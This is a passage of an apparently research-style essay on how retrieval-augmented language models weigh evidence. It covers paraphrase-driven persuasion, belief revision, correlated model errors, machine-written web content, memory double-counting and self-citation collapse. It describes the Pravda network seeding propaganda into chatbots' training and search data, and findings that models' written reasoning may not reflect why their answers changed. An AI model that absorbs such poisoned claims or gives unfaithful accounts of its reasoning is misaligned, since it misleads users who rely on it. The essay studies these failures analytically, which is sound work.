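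Naphade tested whether models can tell repetition from independent support. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested questions and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question, with nearly equal numbers on each side. For 200 of the questions, the prompt contained up to ten documents that opposed the model's prior, either all different or all paraphrases of a single document. Ten paraphrases should count as roughly one document, but they changed more answers than the different documents did.

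| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Answers changed by paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, different documents were more persuasive than paraphrases when the prompt held only one or two documents, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained a document on each side. Llama was only 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its prior answer when the document agreeing with it came first, a much smaller order effect than in search agents.

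So these models respond to quantity even when it adds no information. It is less clear whether they also respond to quality. GroupQA labels documents as strong, medium or weak according to signs such as citations and expert testimony, but Naphade considered the labels too subjective to use in the experiments. About three-quarters of the documents are labelled weak, and one of the published examples of "No" evidence is only a bibliography entry. Ten paraphrases of one usable argument might reasonably sway a model more than a mixture that includes several such documents.

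To test whether a model responds to the quality of evidence, a tester could change only the evidence behind a claim, keeping the claim and the document's length fixed. One version might describe a randomised trial of 2,000 people and another a single person's experience. If the trial changes the model's answer less than two copies of the anecdote do, the model is giving more weight to the number of documents than to the quality of their evidence.

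Removing the documents one at a time is more reliable than asking the model which one mattered. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, it named the right one on only 26% of questions.

### Attachment to a belief or to the word "yes"

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, studied what happens when new facts overturn an answer a model has already given. Their puzzles use invented words so that the model can't rely on remembered facts. For example, a model might be told that objects made of titanium are generally cubic, asked whether a particular object is cubic, and then told that the object is an exception. After each new fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown, and a program calculates the correct answer.

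For cases where the model's previous answer was yes, the researchers subtracted its accuracy when the new fact undermined that answer from its accuracy when the new fact supported it. They did this for general rules with exceptions (default reasoning) and for properties that categories pass down to their members (inheritance). The difference was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task.

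| Model | Accuracy when the new fact supports "yes", default reasoning | Accuracy when it undermines "yes", default reasoning | Gap, default reasoning | Gap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 0.065 |

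Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering almost removed its gap on default reasoning. Reasoning doesn't always close the gap, though. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and it had a large gap on the same task.

The gap doesn't show that a model is attached to its belief. Both sides of the comparison start from a "yes" answer, and the measure leaves out cases where the correct answer changes from no to yes. A model that tends to answer "yes", or one that ignores every new fact, would also do well when the new fact supports its answer and badly when the fact undermines it.

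To separate these explanations, the tester can write each puzzle in two forms, one asking whether the object is cubic and the other whether it is something other than cubic. If a model changes from yes to no in 20% of the cases where it should, but from no to yes in 80%, it is biased toward "yes". If both rates are 20%, it tends to keep whichever answer it gave. The tester can then give it all the facts at once, with no earlier answer, to see whether it has trouble revising its answer or understanding the puzzle.

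Tests also need to count "unknown" answers separately. GPT-5-mini was right on only 20% of the updates that undermined a "yes" answer, but it kept its first answer to the end on only 2% of the questions whose correct answer changed during the conversation. Some of its errors may have been switches to "unknown", which the scoring treats as wrong even though the model gave up its earlier answer.

Jeripity Venkata avoided the yes-or-no problem by using questions whose answers are names. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false claim 85% of the time, down from 99%, and GPT-5.5 adopted it 84% of the time, down from 98%. Both models adopted about 71% of false claims about well-known facts, compared with about 95% for obscure ones, which fits the prediction that a firm prior lowers trust. But the prompt in this version also included a statement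 that a new source disagreed, which may have caused some of the resistance that looks like attachment to an earlier answer.

### What written reasoning reveals

A model's prior beliefs can shape its written reasoning, so the reasoning may not show whether the model weighed a document fairly. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) estimated small language models' beliefs from the answers they gave without reasoning, then compared these beliefs with the reasoning the models wrote. The main analysis used Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model's initial belief was firm, it wrote shorter explanations, gave fewer reasons against the other options and more often ended with its original answer. Some of this is reasonable, since firm beliefs are often right, but the model also tended to keep its answer when it was confidently wrong.

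A model's reasoning can also stay much the same when its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the explanations a model gave when it answered the same question in opposite ways under different conditions. Once statements about which source the model relied on were removed, the explanations were usually very similar. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

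These results seem to conflict with the benefit that Qwen3-32B got from extended thinking. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. The *DERELAB* puzzles have rules that a model can apply step by step, whereas common-sense and contested questions depend more on judgement. Timing may also matter. In Naphade's experiment, the model answered before reasoning, and its average probability for yes changed by less than one percentage point.

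### Misreading contrary evidence

Economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag described a different failure in *First Impressions Matter* (1999). The agent in their model sometimes misreads evidence against its current belief as evidence for it. The agent doesn't know it does this, and it updates correctly on what it thinks it has read.

Misreading opposing documents does more damage than ignoring them. Suppose B is true, documents are right two times in three, and the agent currently believes A. An agent that ignores opposing documents drifts towards A once it ignores more than half of them, the same threshold as for a filter. An agent that misreads them drifts towards A once it misreads more than a quarter, because each mistake takes a document away from B's side and adds it to A's. If the agent starts at 60% for A and misreads 40% of the documents that oppose its current belief, it has a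 40% chance of becoming certain of A, even with unlimited documents. Without the misreading, it would eventually learn that B is true.

A tester can check for misreading by asking the model which side each document supports and seeing whether its mistakes favour its prior. The models Naphade examined identified the side correctly at least 76% of the time and did worst when most of the documents were on one side. Naphade doesn't report whether the errors favoured the models' priors. In *DERELAB*, GPT-5.1 described 64% of the undermining facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the right answer after only 3.5% of them, so misreading can't explain most of its failures.

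Misreading also makes filtering more dangerous. If the search keeps a share $k$ of opposing documents, the model misreads a share $q$ of those, and documents are right with probability $p$, a wrong belief grows stronger when

$$k(1-2q)<\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the earlier example, a search that keeps 75% of opposing documents was safe when documents are right two times in three, but only if the model reads them correctly. If the model misreads one in five opposing documents, the left side falls to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, and the same search leads it towards the wrong answer.

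## Checking the Bayesian model's assumptions about sources

The sampling model supports filtering only if sources' errors are independent of the error in the prior, inaccurate sources scatter widely, accurate ones are right on average, and the reader can't tell the two apart. Martinez and Tenev had in mind people choosing among news outlets and acquaintances. Independence is harder to assume for a language model, because it gets most of its prior from text, and much of that text comes from the web it later searches.

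### When the prior and the page share an origin

*Optimal Echo Chambers* assumes that the errors in an agent's prior and in a report are independent. Under that assumption, when the two agree closely, both are probably near the truth. This inference fails if both rely on the same bad study, because they will then agree whatever the truth is. The paper notes this exception in a footnote, saying that an agent who realised that a news report cited the primary source behind her own prior "would want to disregard it in favor of new information".

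A language model has no record of which documents produced a given belief. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as the largest source of text for training language models. So when a model that expects caffeine to help memory retrieves an old article reporting that it does, the article may be one of the texts that created the expectation.

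Suppose there is a probability $c$ that an article merely repeats whatever the prior came from. Otherwise it is an independent document, right two times in three. The likelihood ratio of an article that agrees with the prior is then

$$\frac{c+(1-c)\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}}{c+(1-c)\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}}$$

With $c = 0$, the likelihood ratio for an agreeing article is 2, and a prior of 60% rises to 75%. With $c = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.25, and the prior should rise only to 65%. A disagreeing article can't be a repeat, so it still has a ratio of 2 in favor of the other side. A shared origin is therefore a reason to give opposing documents more weight than agreeing ones, whereas filtering by agreement gives them less.

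No published study appears to measure $c$ for a working system. Publication dates help a little. A document published after the model's training ended can't have shaped the prior, but it may repeat older text that did.

The independence assumption holds best for recent events. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models the same question about each of the 35 US Senate races on each of the 18 days before the November vote. The models' training had ended well before then, so the latest polls and campaign news had to come from search. But a model's prior about recent news is also weak, so a source's agreement with it is only weak evidence of the source's quality.

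### Shared mistakes across language models

A page that appeared after training can still share the model's errors if another language model wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

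Newer work also finds that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge factual claims and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

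These figures allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a second model's agreement provides. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they erred independently and chose wrong options at random, the second would match the first 80% of the time when the first was right and 6.7% of the time when the first was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 12. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the ratio falls to about 3.5. A correlation of 0.36 lowers it to 3. The inputs come from different tests, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a page by another company's model adds little more evidence than a page by the same company's.

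Models can share wrong answers for reasons other than shared training text. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and some answer keys are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident wrong answers shared by GPT and Claude models in a small set of hard questions, and it lists flawed questions among the explanations. For a reader of search results, the cause matters less than the effect, which is that a machine-written page's agreement with the model is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

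### Bad sources that cluster near the prior

Screening by distance assumes that reports from low-type sources scatter widely. *Optimal Echo Chambers* says in another footnote that these reports might instead have low variance and no connection to the truth, in which case sampling close to the prior would fail to screen out those sources.

The model does not require low-type sources to be independent of one another. They can all be wrong in the same way, because the agent reads only one report. Correlation between sources does matter for a system that reads many reports. In the earlier worked example, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors of any two reports would raise the error variance of a twenty-report average from about 0.09 to 0.59. Copying among sources therefore does not affect the model's proof, but it makes reading more reports, the main alternative to filtering, less effective.

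The filter fails when sources copy the prior. Suppose the earlier parameters still hold, with a prior of 4 points and a standard deviation of 1, but the collection is now 40% high-type, 40% low-type and 20% copies of the prior. The copies vary slightly around 4 (with a variance of 0.1) whatever the truth is.

| Figure in the document | Distance from the prior | High-type chance, no copies | High-type chance, with copies | Chance it is a copy | Average squared error, no copies | Average squared error, with copies |
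|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 62% | 28% | 55% | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 61% | 44% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 57% | 56% | 1% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 2 | 42% | 42% | under 1% | 2.08 | 2.08 |

If there are no copies, the report closest to the prior is the most credible. Including copies moves the peak in credibility to a distance of about 0.9 from the prior, and a document that exactly matches the prior is then more likely to be a copy than anything else.

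A tight filter that accepts only reports within half a point of the prior raises the high-type share from 50% to 62% in the original mix. In the mix with copies, it lowers the share from 40% to 33%, because nearly half of the reports it accepts are copies. A reader who doesn't know about the copies also becomes overconfident. After one report of exactly 4, the standard deviation of their estimate falls from 1 to 0.70, when it should fall only to 0.88.

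The last two columns suggest a test. A tester can take numerical questions with known answers, measure each retrieved document's distance from the model's closed-book estimate, and average the documents' squared errors at each distance. If errors shrink steadily as documents get closer, the results fit the sampling model. If they level off within about one standard deviation, the collection probably contains many copies. The test needs plenty of questions that the model gets wrong without search, since a copy of a correct belief is also correct.

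### How much of the web is machine-written

The 20% in the example is an assumption. The closest measurement is the share of the web that language models wrote, which loosely bounds how common one kind of copy is.

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and counted those that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, correcting for the detection software's errors. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) counted whole sites where most of the prose is machine-written, both in Common Crawl and in Bing's results for 10,000 how-to searches. Two other studies examined what AI systems cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected ChatGPT's references for questions that mostly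 compare things such as products and businesses.

| What the study counted | Machine-written share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Websites, January to July 2026 | 20.9% | He and Govindan |
| Websites in Bing results, 2025 | 13.6% | He and Govindan |
| Sources cited by four AI search engines | 16% | Allaham and Diakopoulos |
| ChatGPT's references, January 2026 | 38.9% | Druck and Smith |
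| ChatGPT's references, June 2026 | 42.7% | Druck and Smith |

The share of pages has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

The two citation studies disagree sharply about ChatGPT. Allaham and Diakopoulos put the AI-generated share of its citations at only 7.3% (Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%). Differences in the questions asked probably explain much of the gap. Questions about health and politics often lead to government sites and Wikipedia, while a search for the best product leads to pages written to sell it. Even within Druck and Smith's June data, the share was 45.8% for comparison questions and 27.5% for others. The detection methods also matter. Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing firm, counted text that their detector labelled as mixed. Allaham and Diakopoulos's figures are probably too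 low, because the detector they used missed 31% of a test set of articles from sites known for AI-generated content.

A machine-written page counts as a copy of a model's prior only if its claims come from what the model learned in training. Someone may instead have used a model to tidy up an accurate account of a new trial. None of these studies compared the claims on a page with a model's closed-book answers, which would give the number needed for the example.

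Commercial motives make copying more likely. He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites sold goods or services more often than other sites, and seemed to make their money from one-off visits. Many shared an owner. A seller of caffeine tablets who wants search traffic has little reason to run a trial, and can cheaply generate twenty articles on caffeine and memory with a chatbot. The claims in those articles would be close to the chatbot's existing estimate, but to a reader they would look like they came from twenty separate sources.

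### Whether retrievers prefer machine-written text

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found that whether neural retrievers rank machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning depends on how the retrievers were trained. Earlier studies had reported that they do. If this were true in general, search results would contain a larger share of possible copies than the web does.

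One study tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections in which each human passage had a machine-written counterpart. Five had been trained on large sets of queries for which people had marked the relevant passages. All five favoured the machine-written versions on every collection, and the difference was usually significant. Results for the general-purpose embedding models were mixed. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12. Among retrievers trained without relevance labels, SimCSE favoured human text on 13.

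Further training on labelled queries shifted the unsupervised retrievers' preference towards machine-written text, which is good evidence that the labels cause much of that preference. According to Huang and colleagues, passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest of a collection, and machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same way. A retriever that learns to favour fluent passages therefore also favours machine-written ones.

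The effect is modest. For the five retrievers with a consistent preference, machine-written versions took about 55% of the top five results on average, counting higher ranks more heavily. If a preference of that size carried over to the open web, machine-written pages that made up 24% of the web would make up about 28% of the results. Because the preference varies so much between retrievers, developers should test their own by adding human and machine-written versions of the same passages to the index and counting how often each version ranks higher.

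### Coordinated propaganda

The Pravda network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network's roughly 150 seemingly independent sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly all taken from Russian state media, officials and influencers. Few people read the sites, which is one reason researchers suspect they are meant for AI systems. One site that The Decoder checked had fewer than a thousand visitors a day.

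In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate. They put 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) notes these figures in an article sceptical of NewsGuard's result.

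Both tests were small and covered different chatbots and stories, so they don't establish how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they did find to gaps in reliable coverage, which could explain both results. A few propaganda pages hardly matter when many outlets have covered a subject, but they may be the only pages a search can find about an invented story that no reliable outlet has denied.

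For the sampling model, it matters whether the false claims reached the chatbot through training or through search. Reports are unclear about this. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline but quotes NewsGuard describing an effort to infiltrate chatbots' "retrieved data".

Suppose the claims come only through search, and a model gives an invented story a 10% probability before searching. If it treated five copies of the story as independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability would rise to 78%. Counted as one source, they should raise it to 18%. A filter that keeps only sources that agree with the prior would drop all five, because they are all far from it, and leave the probability close to 10%. In this case filtering works as its defenders hope, even though the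 bad sources repeat one another.

If the claims got into the training data, the same filter does harm, because a model that has learned to assign the story a 90% probability would retrieve the copies and drop the corrections. At least one developer has acted on this risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the network's domains from a model's training data.

A tester can distinguish the two cases by asking about each false story with search turned off and then on. If the chatbot repeats the story only with search on, the prior still offers some protection. If it repeats the story with search off, agreement with the prior doesn't indicate a source's quality on that subject.

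### Accurate sources with a lean

The sampling model assumes that high-type sources are right on average. The paper calls this assumption unimportant because an agent who knows that its high-type sources average half a point too high can subtract half a point. However, the agent can't make this correction without knowing the size and direction of the bias.

Averaging more reports doesn't remove a bias they share if the agent doesn't know about it. Twenty independent high-type reports on caffeine have a combined error variance of 0.025. If the reports run 0.5 points too high because journals prefer to publish positive trials, the bias adds 0.25 to the average squared error, ten times as much as the remaining random error. An unknown bias can also put the filter in the wrong place. *Optimal Echo Chambers* notes that an interval centred away from the prior might work better for an agent when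 sources are biased, though its own model allows only a symmetric one.

Whether a source's lean can be corrected depends on the subject. Elections produce results, so anyone can compare a pollster's past figures with past votes. For research on caffeine and memory, a tester would need something like a register of trials that includes unpublished ones.

Some sources have a lean that is obvious from who runs them. In Miyazaki and Thompson's audit, almost a fifth of GPT's citations were to candidates' campaign sites. These sites are good sources for what a candidate promises but poor ones for whether the promises would work, and a reader who knows whose site it is can allow for that. Claude almost never cited campaign or government sites. Over half of its citations were to news outlets, whose lean is less obvious and so harder to correct for.

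### How much of a source's quality is hidden

Agreement is only a proxy for quality, and a document's domain, author and date can be used to judge some of that quality directly. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the web's most linked-to domains contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked-to, and that .gov and .edu sites have less of it than .com sites. However, whether AI wrote or edited a text is only a rough guide to whether the text is true.

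Other signs appear only when a system checks more than one page of a site. A method by He and Govindan misses 15% of mostly machine-written sites when it checks one page per site, but about 1.5% when it checks fifteen, and it wrongly flags only 0.12% of human-written sites. A search agent that opens one page per site doesn't get this added accuracy, though a developer could check sites in advance.

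A source's appearance can also mislead. In September 2026, NewsGuard examined 168 answers by seven chatbots to questions about the midterms. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but belongs to a political network, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has an interest in showing that chatbots need them. The audit also doesn't show that the sites' quality was hidden from the chatbots, since a chatbot may have information about who runs a site and not mention it.

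A system could also try to judge quality by checking whether different models rely on the same outlets. Miyazaki and Thompson found that when models were asked the same question on the same day, most pairs had fewer than 10% of their sources in common. The news outlet that GPT used most was AP, while Claude used Yahoo most, Gemini PBS and Grok the *New York Times*. But a count of shared pages understates how much the evidence overlaps, because Yahoo republishes other outlets' stories and two different pages may carry the same report. Agreement between the models' answers is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem.

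The model also assumes that enough good sources are available. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that several major news organisations block AI companies from collecting their pages, so AI systems have to search among the rest. It also cites Forum AI's finding that about 15% of chatbot answers referred to at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. A filter can't raise the share of high-type reports if the best ones never enter the pool, however well the radius is set.

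Where a system has the least information about its sources, a page that agrees with its prior is also more likely to be a copy. This limits how useful agreement is for judging obscure sites, which have no reputation to go on. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, 59% of the domains received only one citation. The 25 most cited domains received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the machine-written sources, so nearly all the machine-written text came from less familiar domains.

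## Testing whether the narrowing grows with repeated use

The agent in the sampling model reads one report and stops. Martinez and Tenev leave open what happens when it searches again. Most retrieval systems do search repeatedly, either within one task or when someone returns with a related question. By then the system may have a new belief, a saved conclusion or a record of which sources seemed reliable, and any of these can influence the next search.

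### When the filter follows the belief

The earlier two-answer example used a fixed filter, which let through every document for A and one in five for B. In this version, the filter favours whichever answer the system currently assigns the higher probability. Documents are still right two times in three, and the system still starts at 60% for A and treats each document as unfiltered.

If B is true, the fixed filter eventually makes the system certain of A, but a filter that follows the system's current belief sometimes lets it reach B. The first document favours B with probability 2/7, and reading it lowers the odds on A from 1.5 to 0.75. The filter then blocks documents for A instead, so the system seldom returns to favouring A. With unlimited reading, it ends up certain of A 62.5% of the time and of B 37.5% of the time. When A is true, the same switching does harm, because early documents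 favouring B leave the system certain of B about 6% of the time.

If beliefs held with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, the system ends up right on 60% of questions with the fixed filter, 71% with the moving filter and 100% with no filter. So re-centring the filter doesn't make this system less accurate, but it makes the answer depend on which documents arrive first. The system can become certain of opposite answers in two runs on the same collection, and a tester who runs each question only once won't see this disagreement.

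On numerical questions, re-centring the range of accepted reports on each new estimate lets the estimate move further from the prior than a fixed range would. Suppose the prior for caffeine's effect is 4 points with a standard deviation of 1, reports have an error variance of 0.5, and the system accepts only reports within 1 point of its estimate. Suppose also that the truth is so much higher that every accepted report is at the top of that range. If the range stays fixed, the estimate can never pass 5. If the range moves with the estimate, the estimate passes 5 at the second report and reaches about 6.4 after ten. If the range also shrinks in proportion to the system's uncertainty, the estimate can't pass about 5.8, however many reports the system reads.

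### Conclusions stored in memory

A system can also become more confident without any filter. Suppose it gives a 60% probability that caffeine improves memory and saves a note saying that it probably does. Later searches retrieve the note three times, and each time the system counts it as an independent document with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds rise to 1.5 × 2³ = 12, a probability of 92%. The probability should still be 60%, because the system would have written the same note whichever answer was true.

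Agents that exchange conclusions can make the same mistake faster. If two agents start out 60% confident and each multiplies its odds by the other's, every exchange squares the odds. Their confidence rises to 69% after one exchange, then 84%, then 96%.

Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, simulated this with agents looking for an object in a network of locations. Two agents with the same weak belief about where it was grew more confident by exchanging beliefs, even though they could not gather new evidence. In another run, four agents with a strong but wrong belief went to the expected location, saw no object and still believed it was there. Both problems disappeared when the agents shared only what their latest observation implied, not their earlier beliefs. Averaged over all starting positions, though, agents found the object about equally often with either method.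 Double counting seems to matter mostly when agents begin with the same mistake, as is usual for a system reading its own notes.

A chatbot's memory can also narrow the questions people ask. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who used ChatGPT to learn about a subject with people who used Google. One ChatGPT user began by asking for a summary of earlier chats. Another asked ChatGPT a general question about nutrition and got a guide based on personal details it had saved the day before. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common the problem is.

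### Sources trusted because they agreed before

A rational person can have good reason to prefer like-minded advisers. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, considers advisers who give coarse advice, such as a recommendation without the evidence behind it. Someone with a strong prior needs strong evidence to change course, so an adviser who recommends the alternative on slight evidence is of little use to them.

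In an example with invented numbers, a person is 80% sure of A (odds of 4 to 1). A cautious adviser, who also leans towards A, recommends B 40% of the time if B is true and 5% of the time if A is true. Hearing "B" from this adviser divides the odds on A by 8 and changes the person's mind. A less cautious adviser recommends B 70% of the time if B is true and 30% if A is true. Hearing "B" from that adviser leaves the person 63% sure of A, so the advice can't change the person's choice.

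The person sensibly picks the cautious adviser and hears "A" 88% of the time. The first "A" raises the odds in favor of A to 6.3, and the second raises them to 10. After that, A would remain the more likely answer even if the adviser said "B". If getting advice takes any time or money, a person who considers one recommendation at a time will now stop asking. When B is true, such a person stops after two consultations 36% of the time. Suen similarly finds that, in general, learning takes longer and the bias can become permanent if getting information takes time or money.

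The argument depends on the advice being coarse, meaning that it gives a source's conclusion without the strength of the evidence. It could therefore apply to a search agent that reads only snippets or verdicts. An agent that reads the trial data can judge the strength of the evidence and has less reason to prefer sources that share its view.

Agreement can also distort judgements of who is well informed. In Suen's model in *Mutual Admiration Clubs* (2008), people use their own priors to judge how much others know. Those with similar beliefs seem better informed, so people sort themselves into like-minded groups, each convinced that its own members know more.

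*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) studies how this kind of trust builds up over many questions. Its agent never learns the true answers. The agent rates each source by how closely the source's reports track the agent's own reasoning, which it wrongly assumes is unbiased. If that reasoning is also very noisy, a small bias can greatly distort the agent's trust.

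In the simplest case, the agent knows how accurate its reasoning is but can't observe which way each issue leans politically. Let $a$ be the correlation between its reasoning and the truth, and $b$ the correlation between its reasoning and one side's position. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the same two correlations for a source. If the truth is unrelated to that side's position, the agent will estimate the source's accuracy as

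$$\hat\alpha=\alpha+\frac{b}{a}\,\beta$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.1. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.8 gets a rating of 0.8. A slanted source with an accuracy of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.8 gets 0.9, so the agent trusts the less accurate source more. If the agent's own reasoning had an accuracy of 0.8, the slanted source would get only 0.6.

Gentzkow and colleagues also find that reading every source, instead of choosing one, may not help, because the agent can still give too much weight to the sources that share its bias. But if everyone has the same single, unbiased source, their disagreements stay small even if they are biased themselves.

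For a retrieval system, the model's closed-book answers would correspond to the agent's reasoning. The mechanism works only if the system keeps ratings of its sources and bases them on agreement with those answers. A system that starts fresh each time has no ratings to distort, and one that checks its sources against known results avoids the problem. The risk is greatest in subjects where the model knows little and the true answer never becomes available.

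### When a system's answers return as search results

A system can also retrieve its own earlier conclusions from the web if someone has published them. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith simulated this with 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their search-marketing firm, Graphite Growth, has a tool for tracking AI systems' answers, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject.

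In each round, a model answered a question ten times using a set of references. It then expanded one or more answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the content. In the Replace All simulation, these articles replaced every reference after each round. In Replace One, one article replaced one original reference per round. In the Search simulation, the articles joined a growing pool, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages.

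Most of the questions asked for a comparison, such as which video games are the best of all time. Druck and Smith counted a run on one of these questions as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items. For other questions, they counted a run as collapsed when the answers in every pair they checked were paraphrases of each other. By these criteria, 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6%) ended in collapse.

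| Simulation | Model | Questions | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 comparisons | 3% | 88% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 comparisons | 3% | 88% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 comparisons | 3% | 80% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 comparisons | 2% | 92% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 742 comparisons | 7% | 74% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 102 others | 8% | 83% |

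Replacing a single reference (10–20% of the total) with a self-written article raised the share of collapsed comparison questions from 3% to 23%. Replacing all the references raised it only to 29%. When the researchers added no self-written articles, the answers didn't collapse.

The models cited 38.9% of their own articles, but only 9.4% of other machine-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. Quality could explain part of the gap, since the models' own articles answered the question more directly. Druck and Smith therefore compared only references that GPT-5.2 had given full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among these, the models still cited 38.2% of their own articles and 13.3% of the others.

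This leaves open whether the models favour an article for its style or because it gives the answer they would have given. Only the second would be filtering by agreement. In nine runs of a question about the best Twitch streamers, a different set of items survived each time, so the process doesn't simply restore the model's prior. It seems to repeat whichever answer was published early, much as the moving filter favours whichever documents arrive first.

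The simulations probably overstate how quickly this would happen in live search. Replace All and Replace One guarantee that the model reads its own articles. Even in the Search simulation, nobody else publishes for 30 rounds, and every new article answers exactly the question the model will face next. The simulations also omit web addresses, which live systems seem to use when choosing sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents on live platforms cited between 1.7% and 34% of the results they received and favoured well-known domains. A new article on an obscure site would therefore be less likely to be cited than in the simulation.

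Still, the Search simulation shows that a self-written article can beat original pages to a place in the results, and the preference for it was large. The worry is more realistic for a narrow subject with few pages, where one article can make up a fifth of what the model reads. Druck and Smith don't claim that collapse is already happening on the web. Many of their questions have no correct answer, so a loss of variety doesn't necessarily make the answers less accurate.

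### Lock-in between people and language models

People can complete the loop without publishing anything, if developers train models on what users say. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a Bayesian model of this. Each user independently measures an unknown quantity. A language model collects all the users' beliefs and broadcasts a summary, which users combine with their own measurements. Everyone treats the others' beliefs as independent evidence, so users count their own past opinions again when those opinions reappear in the summary.

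Let $N$ be the number of people plus the one language model, $\lambda_1$ the weight the model gives each person, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives the model. One trip from the people to the model and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The group locks in a false value when

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

Above this threshold, old opinions gain weight faster than new measurements do. With 100 people and one language model, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give the model less weight as the group grows, so a large user base doesn't guarantee lock-in.

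The theorem shows that the group will be wrong, but not by how much. In this model the early measurements are unbiased, so the average across a hundred people could be close to the truth. Overconfidence is the more certain harm, because new evidence can no longer correct the error. If the users began with a shared bias, the error could also be large.

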